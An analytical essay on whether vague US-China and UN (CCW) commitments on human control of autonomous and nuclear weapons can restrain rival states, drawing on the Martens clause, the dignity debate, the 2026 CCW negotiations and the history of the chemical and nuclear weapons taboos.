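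The Shenzhen understanding is no clearer. The commander launched the operation herself, so she has complied with Bessent's last version. Under his first version, she has broken the understanding up to 20 times if a munition's choice of radar counts as a "military decision".

### Is the vagueness useful?

The best argument for vague wording is that precise wording may prevent any agreement. If the negotiators in Lima had tried to define control over nuclear decisions, they would have had to discuss how each country detects attacks and passes on orders, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. By leaving the definition open, they reached what Sunstein would call an incompletely theorized agreement.

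Such a text can also be useful later. An American diplomat could ask a Chinese one whether the Lima sentence allows software to confirm a missile warning, and the Chinese diplomat would find it hard to answer that the subject did not concern Washington. Leaders can repeat old wording when they are not ready to agree on anything new. The sentence about nuclear war in the Shenzhen declaration goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022.

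That history is also a warning, because in February 2022, less than two months after repeating the sentence, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. He did not use nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say he broke the pledge, and he could sign it again in 2026. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the latest repetition positive but said action on disarmament had to follow.

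Jiang Tianjiao, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that vague terms let both sides claim to be complying. This would be easy with the radar munitions. If an American commander used them, Washington could cite her informed decision, even if Beijing objected that nobody had confirmed the targets. Beijing could defend its own use of them by saying that operators could have recalled them. Each government could choose whichever meaning suited it at the time. This is a problem for premise 3, because a promise cannot restrain a government that can describe almost anything it does as keeping that promise.

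Vague wording could even make a crisis worse. If Chinese generals believed that the Americans had promised to confirm every target, they might take an ordinary use of the munitions as proof of bad faith, even though the Americans had never understood the promise that way. Without an agreement, the generals would not have expected this confirmation.

The vagueness does more harm for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. Both governments condemn the central nuclear case, a machine that launches a missile by itself, so the shared phrase rules out at least that. Their wording is unclear mainly about the steps before the decision, which are also important. On conventional weapons, the disagreement includes weapons that armies have owned for decades and want to keep. Premise 2 therefore has some support for the decision to use nuclear weapons, where both governments also have strong selfish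 reasons to keep a person in charge. It has much less support for the rest of military AI, which Bessent was talking about.

The Shenzhen understanding also has no agreed text, so it lacks the main advantage of deliberate vagueness, which is giving later negotiators wording they can use. Bessent's three versions seem more like loose remarks on television than careful drafting.

The two governments could improve on this without agreeing on a definition. They could officially exchange their own definitions, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did, and then each say how it would judge a short list of weapons, including one like the radar munitions. The new AI dialogue would be a suitable place for this. Both militaries would have reasons to refuse, because an opponent would learn from a precise answer when their weapons have to wait for a human, and because the exercise might show that the leaders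 had agreed on very little.

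## Humanity, dignity and public conscience in the autonomous weapons talks

Diplomats disagree about what human control means and why it matters. In the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), supporters of strict rules often make the moral argument that a killing no person chose offends humanity, human dignity or the public conscience. "Humanity" and "public conscience" have been part of the law of war since 1899, while "dignity" became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons only in the 2010s.

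### The Martens clause

In 1899, delegates from 26 states met in The Hague and wrote rules for war on land. They could not agree about civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to be free to execute them. Belgium and other small states, which expected to be occupied, wanted the law to protect such civilians. To settle the dispute, Fyodor Martens, a law professor in the Russian delegation, proposed a preamble declaring that, in cases the new rules did not cover, people remained under the protection of international law derived from custom, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience".

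Both sides could sign the Martens clause because it did not settle who was right about the civilians. Later treaties, including the CCW, repeat the clause with small changes. The CCW's preamble refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Lawyers disagree about how the Martens Clause applies to a weapon that no treaty mentions and that most people find revolting. On the narrow reading, the clause only confirms that customary law still applies where treaties don't, so the weapon's opponents must find a customary rule against it. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that the clause adds little to the law on autonomous weapons, because treaty rules on attacks already cover them. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves legal standards, and a weapon that violates them badly enough is unlawful even without a specific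 rule. Some lawyers take a middle position and use the clause to choose between two possible interpretations of an existing rule.

The International Court of Justice considered the clause in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked it whether nuclear weapons were legal. Russia argued that the clause was obsolete, because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the code that the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. Britain argued that the clause could not make a weapon illegal by itself. The court answered that the clause's continuing applicability was "not to be doubted", but it used the clause only to confirm that international humanitarian law (IHL) covers nuclear weapons. It did not hold that the public conscience made them illegal.

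Russia accepts the Martens Clause, which its own delegate wrote, but still resists campaigners' broad reading of it. In submissions to the UN on autonomous weapons, Russia has argued that humanity and public conscience are not sufficient grounds for prohibiting a weapon.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the moral case against machine killing to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He and others have put the argument in different ways, but its main steps are these:

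1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that anyone who kills him must take into account.
2. To take it into account, someone has to consider whether this person should die, and has to answer for the decision.
3. A machine cannot do this.
4. When an autonomous weapon picks a person as its target, no human does it either.

Therefore the weapon wrongs the person it kills, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him.

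Heyns defended the third step by saying that machines lack "morality and mortality". He argued that they do not know what it is to die, so they cannot understand what they are taking from someone else. The Holy See, a party to the CCW, similarly says that moral judgment is more than a set of algorithms. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, has urged governments to act before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

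In a 2018 report on ethics, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that how people die in war matters, as well as whether they die, and that this includes how the decision to kill them was made.

The ICRC's proposed rules are more practical. In a working paper for the last round of expert talks, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026), such as tanks. A farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, so a weapon that attacks it an hour after they leave may kill a family.

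The commander's radar-hunting munitions could be legal under these rules, since a military radar is also an objective by nature. But the radar has a crew, and nobody considered whether its members should die. The dignity argument does not explain why killing them this way is acceptable when using a drone to hunt soldiers is not. The ICRC's distinction makes more sense as a precaution against mistakes, because software can recognize a radar more easily than it can tell that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

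The dignity argument against autonomous weapons also seems to apply to ordinary ones. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider whether each soldier in it should die. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why an autonomous drone attack on the same trench is not. Defenders of the argument can reply that the officer who ordered the shelling chose the place and the moment, and knew roughly who was there. But an officer who sends the drone to that trench for ten minutes makes the same choices with the same rough knowledge.

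The comparison with artillery fails when the drone searches a whole province for a week, because its commander has little idea whom it will attack. The dignity argument therefore supports limits on area and time better than it supports a complete ban. Its defenders could avoid this conclusion by saying that shelling also wrongs the soldiers in the trench, but few governments would accept a principle that makes so much of ordinary warfare wrong.

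The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do and kill fewer of them. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, and it does not get frightened or want revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

If soldiers capturing a town would mistakenly kill ten civilians and machines would kill three, someone who opposes the machines on grounds of dignity has to accept seven more deaths. Heyns recognized this difficulty and wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no degree of technical skill can justify it. His position is consistent, but it will not persuade a government that judges weapons by how many civilians die.

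The United States and Russia both argue that autonomy in weapons could reduce casualties. An American working paper of 2018 listed ways in which it could reduce harm to civilians. In September 2026 Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects that concern international humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An appeal to humanity can therefore support either a ban on these weapons or a program to build them. This is a bigger problem for premise 2 than a dispute about borderline cases, because supporters and opponents of a ban draw opposite conclusions about the weapons as a whole.

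### How could anyone know the public conscience?

Campaigners often cite opinion polls. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one percent opposed using such weapons, 22 percent supported it and the rest were unsure. Two thirds of the opponents said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Majorities in the United States, China and Russia were opposed, though the American majority was narrow.

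The question was abstract, and people answer differently when they know more about the alternatives. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in a 2016 study, *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, by giving groups of Americans different scenarios. Respondents were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens clause.

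Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, researchers in Prague, reached a similar view in *Algorithmic Aversion*, an experiment with American adults. Participants initially disliked autonomous weapons, but how much they disliked them depended heavily on the weapon's accuracy. Arkin would hope for this result. If dignity were the public's main concern, accuracy should not matter so much.

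To compare public conscience in rival states, researchers have to ask both publics about the same scenario, as Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues did when they extended their work to China, Germany and Brazil. Even identical answers from Americans and Chinese would not show that either government feels bound by them. Opinion about a distant weapon may also change in wartime, when a country's own troops are at risk.

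The word "dictates" suggests something firmer than a majority that depends on the scenario. Treaties and General Assembly votes are alternative evidence, with the advantage that governments take part in them deliberately. But they record the conscience of governments, and a government that votes against a resolution can deny that the others speak for humanity.

### From the December draft to the September text

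The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft contained the Martens clause almost word for word. The draft also called on states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when their forces use autonomous weapons, and it tied human judgment and control to compliance with "international law, in particular IHL".

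The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Three sources together show what changed. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of part of the bargaining. Human Rights Watch listed the main deletions after the meeting, and the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the final text to a United Nations committee the following week.

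| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity and public conscience | The Martens clause | Very probably kept |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| The law that control must serve | "International law, in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
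| The role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making or acquiring weapons that no one could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it, with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Design and development | The prohibitions apply here as well as to use | References removed |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | Not yet in the draft; added in 2026 | Removed |

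On 3 September the chair went through most of the draft paragraph by paragraph. Nobody objected to paragraph 30, which must be the Martens clause if the paragraphs were still in their December order. Human Rights Watch does not mention the clause among the deletions. The paragraph was easy to accept because every party to the CCW had already accepted the same words in the treaty's preamble and could go on reading them narrowly. Ukraine's delegate tried to give "humanity" a little more weight by saying his government assumed that the IHL principles in the text included humanity and military necessity, and that these would be a minimal basis for future rules.

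The group had also once agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work, in its 2019 guiding principles, which the United States, China and Russia all accepted. The draft still referred to ethics on 1 September 2026, when a delegate praised the reference in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

American and Russian diplomats removed the document's ethical reference on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many others had. The Post reported that the diplomats also removed the requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision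 for people to review targets that AI had identified.

Neither government explained these deletions to the Post, but the American delegate had described his general approach in open session on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he asked that the text state legal principles accurately and make clear when something was not a legal principle. The reference to ethics would not have met that request, because it came at the end of a sentence about assessing legal obligations. A commander required to show due regard for ethics could also fairly ask whose ethics were meant.

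Delegates also argued that day about whether the text should ask for anything beyond the law. The American delegate wanted the text to link measures such as testing weapons and reducing bias explicitly to compliance with IHL. Switzerland was willing to consider this, but pointed out that the measures were only recommendations, so states could recommend measures useful for other purposes.

Bangladesh and Panama wanted to keep the broad reference to international law, according to another United Nations transcript from the same week. Bangladesh's delegate named other rules that could apply, including human rights obligations and the law on when states may use force. Israel's delegate objected that the phrase could bring duties from other bodies of law into a paragraph about armed conflict. Canada and Britain supported an American alternative, which Britain's delegate said matched the CCW's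 preamble and would cover all the relevant obligations.

The chair's summary suggests that something like this alternative prevailed. If so, Human Rights Watch is right that the law became narrower, but may overstate the change. "International law applicable in armed conflict" often means international humanitarian law. But some human rights law also applies in wartime, so Bangladesh can argue that the phrase includes it and Israel that it does not.

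The December draft began its list of banned weapons with "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use". Russia proposed "must not be used" instead and called the change purely stylistic. India sympathized. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru objected because they want an agreement that clearly separates prohibited weapons from regulated ones, though Norway's delegate admitted that the two versions meant more or less the same. The next day, Turkey read out a list of paragraphs containing "must", which suggests that Russia at least partly got its way.

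The United States and Russia did not always work together. The draft had stated that international humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The chair cut those words after the United States pointed out that some rules, such as those on mines, apply only to particular technologies. Russia asked him to put them back. Russia also wanted people to be both "responsible" and "accountable" for their decisions, and the American delegate asked for time to consider what "accountable" meant.

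China played little part in the open discussion of wording. Its delegate said on 3 September that China had made concessions and still had concerns about specific paragraphs, but did not say which. After the meeting China welcomed the report.

### Does "control" add anything to the law?

Delegations had argued for more than a year about the new order of words, "control and human judgment". In 2025 the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It also said that states understood such terms differently and that treating them as a single standard left more room for differing interpretations. Israel welcomed the new order in 2026 because the old one might suggest that someone had to control the weapon continuously. Human Rights Watch wanted the word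 "human" attached to both nouns.

Singapore argued against continuous human control on practical grounds, saying that an air defense system may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey, a major exporter of military drones, stated how it interpreted the text. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey read "must" as describing duties that a state already had under treaties it had joined. It did not accept that the paragraphs reflected customary law, which would bind it even without a treaty. It also opposed using the group's work as a step toward a binding treaty. The chair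 promised to put the statement on the record, and no other delegation responded.

The ICRC partly agrees with Turkey. Its delegate had said earlier in the week that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, and that the duty to control a weapon's effects is not a new rule. Turkey concludes from the absence of a new rule that the text adds no obligations for its forces. But the ICRC reasons that if existing law already requires commanders to anticipate and limit what their weapons do, then states must limit targets, time and area to comply with it.

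Suppose a Turkish commander sent out a swarm of drones for a week with no limit on where they could go. The ICRC would say that she had broken the law, because she could not have known what they would hit. Turkey could correctly answer that the law sets no maximum duration or area. It could add that her forces had tested the drones and judged them able to tell soldiers from civilians. Both sides could quote the September text in support, but nothing in it settles the disagreement. This bears on premise 3, because a government that has stated on record that a word adds no duties has little to fear from someone who later quotes the word against it.

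### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Russia has opposed all of them. The United States voted for the first two, under Biden, and against the third, in 2025. That resolution called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (resolution 80/57).

On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained, along with Iran, Saudi Arabia and six others.

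If votes are evidence of the public conscience, this is strong evidence that most governments want rules, but much weaker evidence that rival states share a conscience. Two of the three main rivals voted no, and the third did not take a side. As with the summit declarations, the American position changed with a new administration, while the arguments about dignity stayed the same.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

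The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty and warned against crossing a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

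Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, demanding that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand. Much of the week's work then moved to closed meetings. Besides rejecting new restrictions, Russia had said in September that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

The United States opposed a binding treaty and had proposed a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* summarizes a Guardian report in which diplomats said the United States was still easier to deal with than Russia. They said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks. Although Washington declined to put human control of autonomous weapons into a treaty, its delegation cited it as common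 ground with Beijing, mentioning that Trump and Xi had discussed it that same week.

**China's** position is less clear. The Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations was more skeptical. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, she described China's position as calculated ambiguity because it favors a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". China does not say what those conditions are. As long as Russia and the United States object, it can support a treaty in principle without giving up any weapon.

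Other governments may have benefited from Russia's conduct too. A diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia (HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

The conference reached agreement shortly before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties settled on "elaborate" instead. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to elaborate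 an instrument by consensus and may recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

A late draft that AFP saw had gone further. It proposed negotiating a framework protocol that would mostly restate existing IHL for autonomous weapons, with new rules "where appropriate". Even if binding, such a protocol might add little to armies' existing obligations, but it would give governments an agreed list of measures to hold each other to. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would add more, because IHL already allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers and the ban would forbid one way of doing so. The December draft contained no such restriction, even before the United States and Russia began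 cutting it.

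## The chemical and nuclear weapons taboos

No army has yet had to give up a useful autonomous weapon to keep a moral commitment, so poison gas and nuclear weapons are the best test of premise 3. Governments have condemned and stockpiled both, and some have lost wars without using either.

### Reasons to leave a weapon unused

Suppose enemy soldiers are holding out in a network of caves, and a general who has poison gas decides not to use it. He may fear that the enemy will retaliate with gas, which is deterrence. He may doubt that gas works in caves. He may be following a habit, since no army has used gas for decades and he does not want to be the first. Or he may think that using gas is disgraceful, or know that his country's allies think so.

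Only the last reason involves a weapons taboo, a norm under which people regard using a weapon as unthinkable or disgraceful, not just against their interests. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) stresses that the taboo is the belief, not the non-use, so non-use alone doesn't show that a taboo exists. The evidence is what leaders said in private and what they did when using the weapon would have been safe and useful.

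| Reason for restraint | What leaders would say in private | When they would use the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | "They would do the same to us." | When the enemy cannot retaliate |
| Little military value | "Something else works better." | When nothing else works as well |
| Habit | "Nobody has done this for decades." | After someone else has done it |
| Taboo | "This is wrong," or "The world would never forgive us." | Rarely, even when it is safe and useful |

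Tannenwald counts both remarks in the last row as signs of a taboo. A leader who avoids a weapon only because he fears other people's revulsion is acting from self-interest, but he has that interest only because they think the weapon is wrong. Moral language could therefore restrain even a government that does not believe it.

The moral and military reasons for not using gas are hard to separate in practice. An army that despises gas will not train with it, and its generals can then truthfully say that gas would be of little use to them.

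### How gas became a special weapon

Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, thinks the taboo owes much to luck. His account in Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* begins at the 1899 Hague conference, which also produced the Martens clause. The delegates banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had built such a shell, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

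Germany broke the promise not to use poison gas in 1915, the first time a major power had something to gain by breaking it. The Germans released chlorine from cylinders on the Western Front and argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Their enemies soon used gas too.

After the war, chemical companies and army gas departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated what gas could do, because the companies wanted tariffs and the departments wanted to avoid being closed. They frightened the public so much that governments again considered a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and pushed through a ban on the first use of gas. That treaty never took effect, because France objected to its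 rules on submarines, but diplomats reused its wording in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each time, they told themselves they were only repeating an existing rule.

This history offers some hope to people who draft weak declarations about AI, since governments accepted the original text because it seemed harmless and later built on it with stronger ones. But they agreed to the stronger texts only after a war in which the original had failed.

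Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, gives luck a smaller role and traces the norm to a much older taboo against poison, which soldiers associated with treachery and invisible killing. If he is right, the diplomats of 1899 were extending an existing revulsion, and a weapon without such a history would be harder to stigmatize.

### Why armies withheld gas in the Second World War

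Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. But the Western Allies and the Axis powers did not use it against each other on the battlefield, although both sides had it.

Historians usually give three reasons why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), gave most weight to the culture of the armies themselves. Officers prepare for the kind of war they believe in, and gas did not fit the British or German army's idea of how to fight, so neither invested enough in it. On this account, the Geneva Protocol did little by itself to prevent gas warfare.

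Price and Tannenwald reply that armies often resist new weapons but rarely abstain from them completely. They think the stigma explains why officers who disliked gas got their way. They also ask why the threat of retaliation deterred gas attacks but not firebombing, which both sides feared and carried out anyway.

The war in the Pacific is the best test, because Japan had little ability to retaliate against an American gas attack. American trials found that gas would be effective against Japanese soldiers defending islands from caves and tunnels, but the United States did not use it. The law cannot explain this, because the Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol until the 1970s. President Roosevelt had publicly called gas "terrible and inhumane" in 1943 (Tannenwald, 2005, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*).

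This is good evidence of a taboo, though a poorly prepared army may have made his decision easier. It does not show a general reluctance to kill, because the government that withheld gas from the caves also burned Tokyo, killing 80,000 to 100,000 people in one night, and then dropped two atomic bombs.

### Ethiopia, Iraq and Syria

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it in its civil war. Deterrence theory would predict these attacks, since none of the victims could retaliate with gas. But it would also predict gas attacks in many wars where none occurred. Price and Tannenwald list France's wars in Indochina and Algeria among the cases in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation in kind.

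The way governments defended their use of gas changed over time. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed could still argue that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Italy instead said that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war, then said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* points out that by refusing to admit they had used gas, the Iraqis helped to confirm that it was unacceptable.

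Denial is a weak form of restraint, however. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers for years and killed thousands of Kurds in the town of Halabja in 1988, and other governments did little to punish it. For premise 3, the mild consequences of being caught matter more than the hypocrisy.

The taboo survived the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, and the rule then became stricter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. If states had merely been in the habit of not using these weapons, the war should have weakened that habit.

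In Syria, the United States and Russia cooperated under that rule and then fell out over violations of it. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of civilians in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Washington and Moscow then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and surrendered about 1,300 tons of chemicals. But international investigators found that Syrian forces went on using chlorine and used sarin again in 2017. Russia disputed the findings and vetoed an extension of the investigation. Both governments still condemned chemical weapons, but they disagreed about who had used them.

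Price defended the taboo that autumn in Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), but he did not claim that gas is necessarily a worse way to die than shelling. He also accepted that the taboo has a drawback, because people who single out gas as abnormal come to treat conventional weapons as normal, and those weapons killed far more people in Syria.

### What American leaders said about the bomb

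In 1945 few American officials thought the atomic bomb needed a special justification. Secretary of War Henry Stimson later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". To find out what changed, Tannenwald examined official records and memoirs from three later wars in which the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

**Korea, 1950–53.** In November 1950 a State Department official warned that an atomic attack might achieve no more than ordinary bombing but would affect world opinion very differently, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected on military grounds, because they had few bombs to spare, saw few good targets, and worried that nobody would fear the bomb if it failed. But according to Dean Rusk, then a senior diplomat, President Truman refused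 to use an atomic bomb even when the air force found that nothing else could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River.

President Eisenhower took office in 1953 wanting to use atomic weapons if they would end the Korean War cheaply. In February, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "moral problem" and a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. On 31 March, Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that the "tabu" on using them "would have to be destroyed". But at the same meeting Dulles said that, given world opinion, "we could not use an A-bomb". The government kept that remark secret until 1996.

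The records of private talks between Eisenhower and Dulles are the most persuasive documents in Tannenwald's case, because the two men wanted the taboo gone and had no audience to impress. But the records do not show that the taboo would have stopped them from using atomic weapons. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald herself says that the taboo gained time and that luck was part of the reason the weapons were not used.

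**Vietnam.** The United States had plenty of warheads and targets by the 1960s. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered "very little, if at all". Officials did worry that a nuclear strike would bring China's army into the war. They also worried about how it would look. The diplomat George Ball warned Johnson in 1965 that the United States would be accused of using nuclear weapons only against non-whites. A 1967 White House memo listed turning part of North Vietnam into a nuclear wasteland as a possible measure, but called it "virtually unthinkable".

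In 1965, the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen got a reaction that looks even more like a taboo. He described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to hurl ordinary metal projectiles at the enemy. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners unanimously opposed the idea because they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever it did to the target.

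President Nixon did not share these scruples. In 1969 his staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He canceled it after huge antiwar protests. The episode is weaker evidence of a nuclear taboo than the meetings of 1953, because the plan was mostly conventional and the protesters objected to the whole war.

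**The Gulf War, 1991.** Colin Powell, the most senior American general, remembered telling the defense secretary, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "We just don't do things like that." President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, though his officials let Iraq believe that he might.

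The Gulf War is a poor test of the nuclear taboo, because the United States was winning easily without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald answers that the country had good conventional alternatives partly because earlier governments, not wanting to rely on nuclear weapons, had paid for them. That is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, since almost any practical reason for restraint could be traced back to the taboo.

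### A taboo or a tradition?

The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. People who hold a taboo do not discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for using nuclear weapons and have considered using them in several crises. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he attributes restraint partly to an informal norm that has developed since 1945. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes his argument that leaders deter themselves because they foresee that the horrendous effects of a nuclear attack would damage the attacker's reputation.

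Paul's account fits Eisenhower and Nixon at least as well as Tannenwald's does. But it poorly fits Cohen's audience, who rejected a weapon that would have had only conventional effects on the battlefield.

Whether the norm is called a "taboo" or a "tradition" affects what one would expect after a violation. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who also prefers "tradition", argues that a tradition is easily disrupted once someone breaks it. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear norm might survive, depending on the circumstances and how other countries responded. The norm against gas has survived violations, which gives her view some support, but the nuclear norm hasn't been tested this way and can't be tested safely.

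Most of the evidence in this debate is American. Tannenwald notes that the Soviet Union acted in Afghanistan as if nuclear weapons did not exist, and the historian Avner Cohen argues that moral reluctance, along with prudence, restrained Israel in 1967 and 1973. But no one has produced Soviet or Chinese records comparable to those of Eisenhower's council, which is a serious gap in an argument about rival states.

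### What the public would accept

If ordinary people hold the taboo, their disapproval should not depend on how useful the weapon is. Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, and just over half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), most people who still preferred conventional missiles were worried about setting a precedent, not about morality.

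*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented a harsher choice. In its scenario, the United States has invaded Iran, and the president can either march on Tehran, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to try to shock Iran into surrender. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience that about 60 percent of Americans would have approved of the bombing if it killed 100,000 civilians, and almost as many if it killed two million.

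When asked which option they preferred, rather than whether they approved of the president's decision, respondents chose the bombing over the invasion when it killed 100,000 people but not when it killed two million, War on the Rocks reports. In another version, which offered a diplomatic settlement that left Iran's supreme leader in office as a spiritual figure, more than 40 percent still chose to bomb.

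Researchers have found substantial support for nuclear use in other democracies as well. Schwartz (2024) tested American planners' 1950 assumption that foreigners would condemn an American nuclear strike more than Americans would. His experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, cast doubt on it. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when the attacker was an allied or partner country rather than their own. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. If allied publics are this tolerant, Dulles overestimated the political damage from using the bomb, at least by today's standards. But his belief in that damage restrained him even if it was wrong.

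Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians before and during the war in Ukraine and found that most disapproved of using nuclear weapons in a conflict with NATO. This is mildly reassuring, though Russians may hesitate to give pollsters their real views in wartime.

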